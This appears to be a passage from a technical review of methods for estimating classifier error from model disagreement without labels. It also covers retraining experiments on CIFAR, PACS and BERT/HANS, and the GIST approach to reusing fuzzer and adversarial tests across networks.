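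The same experiment also supported using disagreement to estimate error. As Kirsch and Gal included inputs with more disagreement, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement was therefore more informative than the calibration bound suggests, and the theorem does not explain why. Their objection shows that theory does not guarantee an accurate estimate on new data. The estimate may still usually work, and the retraining experiments address that question.

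### Independent errors

The other approach is much older. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true responses from the current estimates of the observers' error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those responses. They describe it as slow but sure, but Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, note that such an algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

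For three models and two possible answers, Platanios and colleagues solve the problem exactly. If the models' errors are independent, the share of inputs that models 1 and 2 both get wrong is e₁e₂. Putting this into the agreement equation and rearranging gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

and the same form holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include model 1, and dividing by the equation for the pair that does not, leaves only e₁:

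(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the true error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. Models 1 and 2 are both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of inputs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they agree on 74%. By the same reasoning, models 1 and 3 agree on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so e₁ is 10%, the true value. Similar calculations recover the other two error rates.

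Taking the positive square root also requires assuming that enough of the models do better than chance. If every model reversed all its answers, the agreement rates would stay the same, but an error of 10% would become 90%. Platanios and colleagues assume that every model does better than chance, while Jaffe and colleagues assume it only of more than half.

Models' errors can be independent within each label without being independent over all inputs, and confusing the two can lead to a wrong estimate. Suppose half the inputs are labelled "yes" and half "no". Three models never err on the "no" inputs, and each errs on 40% of the "yes" inputs, independently of the others. Each has a true error of 20%. But their errors are not independent over all inputs, because they all occur among the "yes" inputs. Each pair of models agrees on 76% of inputs, and the formula gives an error of only 14%.

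*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes a broader criticism along these lines. It accepts the general agreement equations but calls the solution for independent classifiers "flawed and logically inconsistent". It points out that an agreement rate reduces the 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers from n models to one number. In the example just given, the formula uses only how often the models agree, not whether they agree on "yes" or "no".

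Jaffe and colleagues use that information. They assume that errors are independent among inputs with the same label, and they estimate each model's accuracy on "yes" and "no" inputs separately. Coding the answers as +1 and −1, they calculate the covariance of each pair of models, which is how far their answers vary together after subtracting each model's average answer. For models 1 and 2 it is

r₁₂ = (1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

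where b is the share of "yes" labels minus the share of "no" labels, and π is the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of input. This is again a product with one factor per model, so comparing pairs separates the factors. In the example, every covariance is 0.36, and the method correctly recovers an accuracy of 60% on "yes" inputs and 100% on "no" inputs.

The method needs a value for b. Sometimes a tester knows it, for instance when the models diagnose a disease whose frequency in the population is known. Otherwise, Jaffe and colleagues estimate it from how three models' answers vary together, or by trying many values and keeping the one that makes the observed answers most probable. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of unlabelled inputs grows, and that the typical error halves when the number of inputs quadruples. With more than two classes,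 they can still estimate how common each class is and how often each model recognises it. But they prove that comparing pairs of models on two-way splits of the classes is not enough, in general, to work out which wrong answers each model gives.

### How realistic independence is

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that independence might nearly hold among advisers who have not talked to each other, or among algorithms with different design principles or separate sources of information. Networks that share a design and training data are close to the opposite case.

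Platanios and colleagues tested the assumption under fairly favourable conditions. They used classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. The classifiers judge whether a phrase names a member of a category such as "river" or "fish", each using different evidence. One uses the spelling of the phrase, and the others use the adjectives, verbs or surrounding phrases that appear with it. The test covered 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases in each for checking the results.

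Pairs of classifiers made errors together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When Platanios and colleagues applied the three-model formula to three of the classifiers, the estimated error rates were wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is small in absolute terms, but many of the true error rates were below 10%. Some estimates were also impossible, falling outside the range from 0% to 50%.

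An alternative method relaxes the independence assumption. It picks the combination of error rates that fits the observed agreement rates and makes errors as close to independent as possible. On NELL, the average mistake fell to 0.5 points, almost six times better, although the method also used a fourth classifier. It ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories.

The results were less accurate on a harder task, identifying from brain scans which of two passages of a novel people had been reading. The average mistake was 4.4 points with eight classifiers. With four, it was 11 points, too large for most purposes when the possible range is only 50 points.

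Jaffe and colleagues also report good results on real data where independence does not hold exactly. Their main example uses ten classifiers that distinguish gamma rays from background signals, each trained on its own random set of 200 examples. Weighting the classifiers by their estimated accuracies gave clearly better pooled answers than an unweighted majority vote. This is weaker evidence that the error estimates are accurate, because the weights can help even if they only roughly reflect which classifiers are better.

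### When all the models fail together

Impossible estimates at least warn a tester that the errors are not independent. Shared failures can be harder to notice. Suppose three models all fail on the same 10% of inputs, and each fails independently on 10% of the rest. Each has a true error of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Every pair agrees on all the inputs in the shared 10%, and on 82% of the others, which makes 83.8% overall. The formula then gives

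(1 − 2e)² = 2 × 0.838 − 1 = 0.676

so the estimated error is about 9%, less than half the true figure. If the shared failures become more common, the estimate gets lower as the true error gets higher.

| Inputs that all three models get wrong | True error | Estimate assuming independence | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 19% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| 20% | 28% | 7.8% | 14.4% |
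| 30% | 37% | 6.8% | 12.6% |

The last column is the estimate a tester would get by assuming calibration. It happens to be fairly close when shared failures make up 10% of inputs, but it moves in the wrong direction.

The relaxed method does not help with these three models. Error rates of 8.9% with fully independent errors fit every observed agreement rate exactly, so the method would choose them. Using more than three models can reveal that independence doesn't fit, but it cannot show whether answers that all the models share are right. If the correct answers on the shared 10% of inputs were changed to match the models' answers, the true error would fall from 19% to 9%, but the models' answers and any estimate calculated from them would stay the same.

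Knowing how answers should relate can sometimes expose shared mistakes. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a later paper with the same main title, adds logical constraints. Consistency checks use contradictions between answers to put a lower bound on the error rate.

### When trained models must agree

Both approaches start from the agreement that a tester observes. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, instead ask when separately trained models must agree. They mainly study models that predict a number. They measure disagreement, D, as the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and error as the average squared difference between a prediction and the true value (mean squared error, or MSE).

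Their proof compares the two models with a third, imaginary model whose prediction is always halfway between theirs. For any two models,

D = 2 · (MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 · MSE_mid)

where MSE_mid is the error of the halfway model. For example, if the true value is 5 and the models predict 4 and 8, the halfway prediction is 6. The squared errors are 1, 9 and 1, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 − 2) = 16, which is the squared difference between 4 and 8. Two models can therefore differ a lot only if averaging them would reduce the error a lot.

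To apply this to neural networks, Eaton and colleagues note that the average of two networks with n internal units is itself a network with 2n units, made by running the two side by side. Let Rₙ be the lowest error that any network with n units can achieve. If training brings both networks within ε of that error, the halfway model has an error of at least R₂ₙ, so

D ≤ 4 · (Rₙ − R₂ₙ + ε).

Two networks must make similar predictions if each is nearly as good as its size allows and doubling the size would barely help. This holds even if the networks have different weights or layouts. Similar results hold for decision trees that predict numbers, and for two common ways of combining many simple models.

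These conditions are demanding. Suppose the true values lie between 0 and 1, and a tester wants a guarantee that two networks' predictions typically differ by no more than 0.05. D must then be at most 0.0025, so ε and the benefit of doubling the size must add up to no more than about 0.0006. Eaton and colleagues prove that the benefit of doubling must fall below any chosen level α at some size no greater than 2^(1/α). For α = 0.05, that is about a million units, but for α = 0.01 it is 2¹⁰⁰, far larger than any real network. They expect real networks to do much better than this worst case, because studies of large networks have found that error falls smoothly as size increases. It is still an assumption that training finds nearly the best network of a given size.

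Eaton and colleagues extend the guarantee to models with several outputs, but it still applies to the numbers that models produce, not to the answers chosen from them. Two classifiers with almost identical probabilities can therefore choose different answers, as in the earlier example of 49% and 51%.

Models can agree and still be wrong. If two models are both very accurate, the formula for D shows that they must agree, since all the errors in it are small. But D is also small if all three errors are large and nearly equal. Eaton and colleagues give an example using stacking, a method that trains many base models and then finds the best weighted sum of their predictions. Suppose nearly all the available base models are useless, but one in a million is perfect. Two teams that each combine 100 randomly chosen base models will almost certainly both miss it. Doubling to 200 would hardly help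 either team, so their combined models will make similar predictions, and both will be badly wrong. The error would drop sharply only once a team combined about a million base models, and until then the teams' close agreement would not show that a perfect model existed.

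## Retraining experiments: networks that differ only in seed or data

Theory relates disagreement to error under various assumptions, but only experiments can show how often real networks disagree. The simplest experiment is to train the same network twice, changing only one source of chance, such as the starting weights, the order of the training examples or the choice of examples. Researchers then compare how often the two networks disagree on new inputs with how often each is wrong. Because they have labels for those inputs, they can check how accurately a tester without labels would have estimated the error from disagreement.

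The two networks differ only in seed or data, so chance must account for every disagreement between them. But the results, like the calibration theorem, apply only to retrained copies, so they are little help in judging how the team's five older classifiers compare with the new one.

### Separate training sets

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, drew two non-overlapping sets of up to 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on each. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with kernel classifiers (which judge an input by its similarity to the training examples), and with decision trees on 92 smaller datasets. In each case, the share of test inputs on which the two classifiers agreed was close to their accuracy, even when that accuracy was low.

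Nakkiran and Bansal found that when two classifiers are each right on 50% of pictures in ten categories, they agree on close to 50%. This is strange because neither independent errors nor identical errors would produce that figure. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, both would be right on 25% of pictures and they would give the same wrong answer on about 3%, so they would agree on about 28%. If they had learned all the same mistakes, they would agree on 100%.

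In a version of CIFAR-10 where the network only has to tell animals from objects, Nakkiran and Bansal deliberately labelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. A network that fitted this training set perfectly then called about 30% of new cats objects, while its answers for other animals were largely unaffected. Its answers to new pictures followed the same pattern as the training labels, including the wrong ones. If that holds in general, a second network's answers can stand in for the labels, and the first network should agree with the second about as often as the first is right. Nakkiran and Bansal prove this, under an assumption about the data, for classifiers that copy the label of the most similar training example, and they conjecture it for neural networks.

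This explanation covers only networks that fit all their training examples, and many networks stop training before that point. It also should not apply to ensembles, because a majority vote tends to remove random label errors instead of reproducing them. Suppose 30% of cats are mislabelled in both the training and test sets, and two ensembles correctly classify every cat as an animal. The ensembles never disagree about cats, but their measured error on cats is 30%.

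The match also holds only on average. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 5,000 pairs of kernel classifiers on 1,000 pictures per classifier. For every test picture, they compared how often a classifier was right with how often a pair agreed. Averaged over all the pictures, the two figures differed by 0.8 percentage points, but on individual pictures they differed by an average of 13 points. A team could use this method to estimate how many of its pictures a classifier gets wrong, but not the chance that it is wrong about a particular one.

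### The same training set

Using separate training sets makes the method impractical, because a tester with a second labelled set could simply test the first network on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained both networks on the same examples. They expected this to fail, partly because networks that share data should share mistakes. The second network would also add no information from fresh labels, which should make its disagreement with the first a poorer guide to error.

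The table gives their averages over 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 pictures.

| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10: error | CIFAR-10: disagreement | CIFAR-100: error | CIFAR-100: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
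| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Disagreement was slightly higher than error when the networks were trained on separate data, but lower than error when they shared the same data, by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on CIFAR-100. So sharing data makes networks agree more, but far less than Jiang and colleagues had expected. It made little difference whether the networks had different starting weights or saw the examples in a different order.

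Jiang and colleagues also varied training settings such as network width and learning rate, and trained a pair of networks for each combination. When both networks in a pair trained on the same data, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A tester could also use disagreement to rank the combinations by error. On CIFAR-10, Kendall's tau between disagreement and error was 0.81 when only the order of examples differed and 0.86 when only the starting weights did. Tau was this high partly because some networks also trained on flipped and shifted copies of the pictures, which made them easy to distinguish from the rest. Within each group, tau was between 0.58 and 0.77, so disagreement put roughly 80% to 90% of pairs of combinations in the right order.

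One extra network is enough for a rough estimate of the error, and using more improves it. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the disagreement of a single pair differed from the error by 11% of the average of the two. Averaging over four pairs reduced this to 3%. Even on familiar data, the match was noticeably worse for simple networks trained on all of MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, but it returned when Jiang and colleagues cut the training set to 2,000 examples.

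### Where the match breaks down

Nakkiran and Bansal warned that agreement between networks becomes a worse guide to accuracy on data unlike the training data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in the same seven categories. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. Both networks in a pair started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer, the order of the training examples and the random alterations to the pictures.

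| Training pictures | Test pictures | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Paintings | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |

The match held approximately for most combinations but clearly failed for the three in the bottom rows. A tester relying on disagreement would have thought that the networks trained on photographs did better on cartoons than the networks trained on cartoons did on paintings. In fact, the photograph-trained networks had more than twice the error. The tester could have inferred from the rise in disagreement from 3% to 21% that cartoons were harder than photographs, but not that the networks were wrong about two thirds of the cartoons.

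The networks also shared many of their errors. If two networks are each wrong on 67.2% of cartoons and disagree on only 21%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 46% of all cartoons.

Jiang and colleagues found that starting both networks from ImageNet weights often brought their disagreement closer to their error. They had expected the shared weights to worsen the match, because these might push both networks towards the same features. For networks trained on cartoons and tested on paintings, error and disagreement were almost equal with ImageNet weights. Without them, error was 69% and disagreement was 42%.

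Kirsch and Gal found that calibration worsens as disagreement increases on ImageNet and PACS, as it had on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. They started with the pictures on which an ensemble's members disagreed least, gradually added pictures with more disagreement, and recalculated the calibration error each time. For PACS, they trained only the final layers of five networks of each of five designs on photographs, then tested them on the other three styles together. These tests included two of the three combinations on which Jiang and colleagues' method had failed.

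The pattern also appeared when Kirsch and Gal examined single designs instead of ensembles of mixed designs. They also ruled out the possibility that the gap between error and disagreement had levelled off only because there were too few heavily disputed pictures to change the average much. On CINIC-10, the first group contained 50,000 pictures, and each later step added about 10,000 more. A tester may therefore get a usable estimate even from a poorly calibrated ensemble, but the PACS results show that testers can't count on this.

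### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that two retrained networks can behave almost identically on an ordinary test set but very differently elsewhere. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from MNLI, the dataset they were trained on.

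Even on those familiar examples, disagreement was a poor estimate of error. On average, two models disagreed on 6.9% of examples, but each was wrong on about 16%. One cause is that all 100 models failed on the same 526 of the 9,815 examples. Those examples account for about a third of a typical model's errors and contribute nothing to disagreement. McCoy and colleagues note that some of these examples are arguably mislabelled, in which case the models may have been right.

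The training procedure may be another cause. The image networks described above fitted nearly all of their training examples, whereas McCoy and colleagues stopped after three passes through the data, which may have been too few to do the same. Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect a network's answers to follow the pattern of the labels if it has not fitted its training set. The shared starting weights are a less convincing explanation, because the PACS networks also shared most of theirs and still disagreed about as often as they erred on familiar pictures. None of these experiments settles the matter, but a tester should not assume that the match found for image classifiers holds for fine-tuned language models.

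The models differed much more on HANS, a test of whether a model understands sentence structure or relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of examples in HANS. In the sixth, which contains five sentence types where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

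| Sentence type | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average error | Highest possible average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 81% | 31% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 59% | 48% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 67% | 44% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 72% | 55% | 50% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 99% | 2% |

The last column follows from the models' average accuracy, m. HANS has only two possible answers, so the formula 2q(1 − q) applies again, where q is the share of models that get an example right. The average of this over a set of examples is at most about 2m(1 − m).

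If a tester had these sentences without labels, disagreement between retrained models would often give some warning of errors on the first four types. A model with 66% accuracy and one with 0% must disagree on at least 66% of the examples, although an average pair would disagree much less often than its models erred. On passive sentences, disagreement would give almost no warning, because nearly every model made the same mistake on nearly every example. Disagreement could be no higher than about 2% while the error was 99%.

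The variation on HANS seems to reflect different solutions to the task, not just small random differences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of these models that did relatively well on shared-words examples by using grammar, and another that failed because it treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. It cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate "basins". A basin is a region of the network's possible weights where training error is low, surrounded by weights with higher error. Models in both basins get nearly the same MNLI score, and the seed determines which basin a run ends up in.

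McCoy and colleagues also review earlier studies that used small artificial tasks. In one, 50 copies of a network all scored above 99% on familiar data, but their scores on one set of unfamiliar data ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. Another study compared six types of network and found that some types generalised the same way on every run, while copies of other types differed widely. The effect of the seed therefore depends on the network's design, so results from one network may not carry over to another. This also limits the BERT results, because BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. These experiments show that such divergence can happen, but they don't measure how large it is in today's language models.

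The seed mattered more for BERT-Large than for BERT-Base, though they are two sizes of the same model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. Without the variation due to the particular test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. A tester could therefore reasonably use an estimate of the average error across BERT-Base runs for any single run, but this would be risky for BERT-Large.

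### Failures that depend on the seed and failures that do not

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer a general explanation for results like those on HANS. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. If those networks behave differently on data from other sources, the procedure does not favour the ones that do well there, and which network the developer gets depends on an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

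They contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure, in which a misleading clue improves performance on the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped it on data of that kind, so training any network to do well on such data would encourage it to use them. If all failures after a distribution shift were like this, retrained copies should all fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language models and models that make predictions from health records. They varied choices, such as the seed, that left the ordinary test score the same, and then ran "stress tests". Some of these compared subgroups of the data, others used shifted data, and others altered one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed when it should not. In every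 application, they found networks that looked equivalent on the ordinary test but behaved differently on the stress tests.

Retraining is a good way to find failures caused by underspecification, because these vary with the seed and so make the copies disagree. It can easily miss failures that the data encourage in every copy. The failures on passive sentences in HANS look like this second kind, as do many of the errors that the networks trained on photographs made on cartoons.

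The team with the new classifier should compare the two copies on its own unlabelled pictures, because close agreement on the old test pictures is no reason to expect agreement on the new ones. If the new pictures resemble the training data and the classifier fits its training set, the disagreement rate is likely to be a fair estimate of the error, though probably somewhat too low. If they differ from the training data, a high disagreement rate is still a warning, but a low one could mean either that both copies are right or that they have learned the same mistake.

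## Test-transfer experiments: reusing inputs generated for one network on another

The disagreement rate estimates how often a network fails, but developers also need examples of its failures to find and fix the causes. Ordinary test pictures provide few, because a classifier with 90% accuracy gets only one in ten wrong. Testers use test generators to search for inputs that a particular network gets wrong. Nobody has to label these inputs by hand, because they keep the label of the original picture. For example, a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a generator adds a little noise.

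Test generators search in different ways. A fuzzer makes small changes to the pixels of an existing picture, favouring changes that push the network towards a mistake. Another method uses a separate image-generating network to produce artificial pictures and adjusts their broader features until the classifier gets one wrong. For text, a program replaces words in a sentence, trying to preserve its grammar and meaning, until the network changes its answer.

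These searches depend on how the network responds, so a tester normally repeats them for every new network. Tambon and colleagues timed all three methods on a computer with a modest graphics card. Fuzzing took about half an hour to two hours to produce 1,000 pictures for one small classifier. Fuzzing a much deeper image classifier took 11 hours. Word substitution took more than three hours to produce about 400 altered reviews. The total time multiplies if the tester uses several generators, which is advisable because each tends to find different weaknesses.

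GIST is meant to avoid most of this work. The team with the new classifier already has tests it generated for its five older ones, and some of those tests will probably make the new classifier fail too. GIST uses similarity between networks to decide which of the old test sets to run.

### How GIST chooses tests

The team can't check directly whether similarity is a good guide for the new classifier, because that would require generating the tests it hopes to avoid. GIST checks it on the reference models instead, in an "offline" phase that the team completes before the new network arrives:

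1. Pick one reference model and treat it as if it were new.
2. Run the other reference models' test sets on it. For each set, record how many of the faults exposed by the chosen model's own tests the set also exposes.
3. Measure how similar the chosen model is to each of the others.
4. Calculate Kendall's tau between the two lists. A high tau means that tests from more similar models expose more of the faults.
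5. Repeat with every other reference model in the role of the new one.

The team can try several similarity measures and keep the one with the most consistently high tau. In the "online" phase, when the new classifier arrives, the team measures its similarity to each reference model and runs the closest models' tests.

A team with only five reference models would learn little from the offline phase. Each round leaves four models to rank, and a random ranking would get at least five of the six pairs right one time in six. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that GIST needs a good supply of reference models and suggest building one from small networks that take little compute to train. They have also published their own networks and tests for others to use.

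### Counting kinds of fault

The main measure of success in the study is fault-type coverage, which counts kinds of fault and not individual failures:

coverage = (fault types exposed by both the reused tests and the network's own tests) / (fault types exposed by the network's own tests)

Suppose the new classifier's own tests would expose 20 fault types. If a reused set exposes 12 types, 8 of which are among those 20, coverage is 8/20, or 40%. The other four are real faults but do not count towards coverage, so coverage can understate what a team gains from reused tests. It can also overstate how thorough the reused tests are, because even at 100% they may miss many faults that the network's own tests also missed. Coverage does not measure the error rate on ordinary inputs either, because generators search specifically for failures.

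To find the fault types, Tambon and colleagues recorded each failing input's correct label, the network's answer and the activations in one of the network's last layers. They then used a clustering program to group inputs with similar records, and treated each group as one fault type.

To check that the groups were meaningful, they retrained networks on 85% of the inputs in a group and tested them on the rest. If the inputs in a group share a cause, retraining should correct the answers on the remaining 15% but not on other groups. With fuzzing, the retrained networks got 45% to 100% of the held-back inputs right, compared with 7% to 12% of inputs in other groups. The separation was less clear with the image generator, where the networks got only about a third of the held-back inputs right for some groups. With text, accuracy was at least 83% on the held-back inputs, but sometimes above 50%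 on other groups. The reviews have only two possible labels, so a small change to the network can easily turn a wrong answer into a right one. The fault types are a reasonable approximation, but different settings for the clustering program would give different counts.

The study also measured neuron coverage. It divided each neuron's activation range into bands, then calculated what share of the bands reached by the network's own tests was also reached by the reused failing inputs. Neuron coverage is far quicker to compute than fault-type coverage, but other researchers have questioned whether reaching more bands makes a test set better at finding faults.

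### Does similarity predict shared faults?

Tambon and colleagues trained five network architectures on CIFAR-10 images: VGG16, VGG19, PreResNet20, PreResNet110 and DenseNet100bc. They also trained BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra to classify short film reviews from the Movie Reviews dataset as positive or negative. They trained ten copies of each architecture with different seeds and generated tests for every copy.

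Each of these networks was the model under test in turn. The reference models excluded other networks with the same architecture, because a team usually needs help with a design it has not tested before. That left 40 reference models from four architectures each time.

The table shows how well three of the six similarity measures predicted fault-type coverage. PWCCA compares the networks' internal activity, while the other two compare their outputs. Each entry is the range of median Kendall's tau across the five architectures. Positive values mean tests from more similar models tended to cover more fault types.

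| Generator | PWCCA | J divergence | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | −0.22 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.43 |
| Image generator | 0.25 to 0.48 | −0.12 to 0.26 | −0.25 to 0.12 |
| Word substitution | −0.03 to 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.63 | 0.00 to 0.42 |

No measure was best everywhere. J divergence worked well on text, where it ordered roughly 73% to 82% of pairs of reference models correctly. It was weak with the image generator, where PWCCA did better. The accuracy gap was generally a poor guide.

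J divergence may have done worse on images because GIST measures similarity on the training data. The image classifiers got 96% to nearly 100% of their training pictures right, so their answers could hardly differ, whereas the text models had training accuracies of only 87% to 91%. Comparing the image classifiers on unlabelled pictures from outside the training set might give a functional measure more differences to detect, but the study did not try this.

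The offline phase can lead to choosing a measure that fails on a new network, as PreResNet20 shows. With fuzzing, PWCCA had a median tau of 0.43 to 0.55 for the other four architectures, so a team that had only those four would probably have chosen it. But for PreResNet20, its ranking of the reference models had a weak negative correlation with the correct ranking (−0.22).

The number of networks also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Ten copies of one architecture tend to resemble a new network to about the same degree, so each tau largely reflects how GIST ranked four architectures. A tester could have guessed some of those rankings from the architectures' names. Tests made for one VGG network worked well on the other, and tests made for BERT worked well on DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT.

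### How much the reused tests recover

A single set of reused tests, chosen with the similarity measure that suited the generator, recovered about 20% to 45% of the fault types that the network's own tests exposed. On text, the set chosen with J divergence was usually among the best available, and only about 7% to 14% of the other sets would have recovered more. Tambon and colleagues conclude that choosing by similarity is always better than choosing at random, but their results for PreResNet20 contradict this. With fuzzing, about half of the other sets were better than the one chosen with J divergence, and more than half were better than the one chosen with PWCCA.

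Combining four sets raised coverage to about 60–80%. Any four sets will expose more faults than one, so the fair baseline is four sets chosen at random. The study compared this baseline with two strategies. The first uses the tests of the four most similar networks, whatever their architecture. The second uses the tests of the most similar network from each of the four reference architectures. The table gives the median coverage for some of the networks.

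| Network under test | Generator | Four most similar | One per architecture | Four at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet110 | Fuzzing | 71.7% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| VGG19 | Fuzzing | 82.8% | 79.7% | 78.9% |
| DenseNet100bc | Image generator | 65.7% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| RoBERTa | Word substitution | 64.9% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| DistilBERT | Word substitution | 61.4% | 76.3% | 70.1% |

On images, choosing the four most similar networks beat random choice by at most 5.5 percentage points, and it made no real difference for PreResNet110 with fuzzing. On text, it did worse than random choice for all five architectures.

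It did worse on text because similar reference models supply redundant tests. The four networks most similar to RoBERTa are likely to include several copies of one architecture, and on text, copies of the same architecture produced tests that exposed much the same fault types. If XLNet often misclassifies sentences with double negatives, for example, four copies of XLNet will supply four sets of tests full of double negatives. Each of the test sets from the networks most similar to RoBERTa recovered about 35% of its fault types. If the sets had overlapped only by chance, four of them together would have recovered 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 82%, but they recovered 65%. On images, the overlap between test sets depended much less on architecture, so this problem was smaller.

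Even on text, taking sets from the most similar networks beat random choice when the tester used only two sets, with 49% to 53% coverage compared with 42% to 46%. The first sets help because they are relevant to the new network, but later ones mostly repeat them. Taking sets from different architectures did even better, beating random choice by 9 to 14 points with two sets and 5 to 9 points with four.

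It is unclear how much of that remaining advantage comes from similarity. The strategy that used one set from each of the four reference architectures relied on similarity only to choose among the ten copies of each architecture. Picking a copy at random might have worked just as well, but the study did not include that comparison.

Tambon and colleagues also trained a larger network, PreResNet1202, which needs about ten times as much computation as PreResNet110. Four reused sets recovered more than 70% of its fault types, which supports using tests from smaller networks on larger ones. The result is again weaker evidence for choosing those tests by similarity, because random choice had already recovered 69% to 79% for the smaller classifiers with the same generator.

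Two features of the design may also make reuse look easier than it would be elsewhere. First, every network's tests were generated from the same starting inputs, so two test sets could contain altered versions of the same picture. A team whose old tests came from different pictures might see less overlap. Second, the networks were small by current standards, and the tasks had only two or ten possible answers.

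### When reuse saves time

With fuzzing and fault types, the offline phase took nearly three hours, mostly for clustering. Generating new tests for any one of the five image architectures took less time than that. Online selection took at most 30 seconds per network. Reuse therefore saves time only if the team has several new networks to test.

Tambon and colleagues scored the trade-off by dividing the share of fault types covered by the time taken, measured as a fraction of the time needed to generate new tests. Recovering half the fault types in half the time scores 1, the same as generating new tests, and anything higher counts as a gain. By this standard, GIST became worthwhile after about two to four networks, though the image generator needed more networks than the other methods. Under this score, missing half the fault types is acceptable if it saves half the time, which would be a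 poor trade-off for a medical or driving system. The score also leaves out the time needed to train the reference models and generate their tests, on the assumption that the team already has them.

A team could also skip the selection and run every test it has. For a small classifier like the team's, this would be simpler and would find at least as many faults. Generating a test takes many passes through the network, but running one takes a single pass. In the image experiments, all 40 reference sets together contained only 40,000 tiny pictures, which a small classifier can process quickly. Selection is useful when the network takes a lot of computation to run, when people have to study the failures, or when developers want a compact set of failures for retraining.

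### Evidence from adversarial examples

Security researchers have studied a similar question for longer, using adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs much like a fuzzer's output. Their transfer studies usually count how many examples built against one network also fool another, rather than how many types of fault the examples expose.

If two networks give the same output for every possible input, any input that fools one must fool the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) studies such networks when they represent inputs differently inside, to separate the effects of outputs and internal activity. Altered inputs transfer perfectly between them, but alterations made directly to the internal activations usually do not. Perfect transfer requires the networks' outputs to match on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, and ordinary test data can't establish that.

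Real networks share far fewer of these faults. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to push a ResNet-18 classifier towards particular wrong answers, and succeeded with 4,586. Only 676 of those 4,586 pictures (15%) also fooled a VGG-16 classifier. VGG-16 gave the same wrong answer as ResNet-18 on 426 of the 676 (63%), compared with the 11% expected if it had picked among the nine wrong answers at random.

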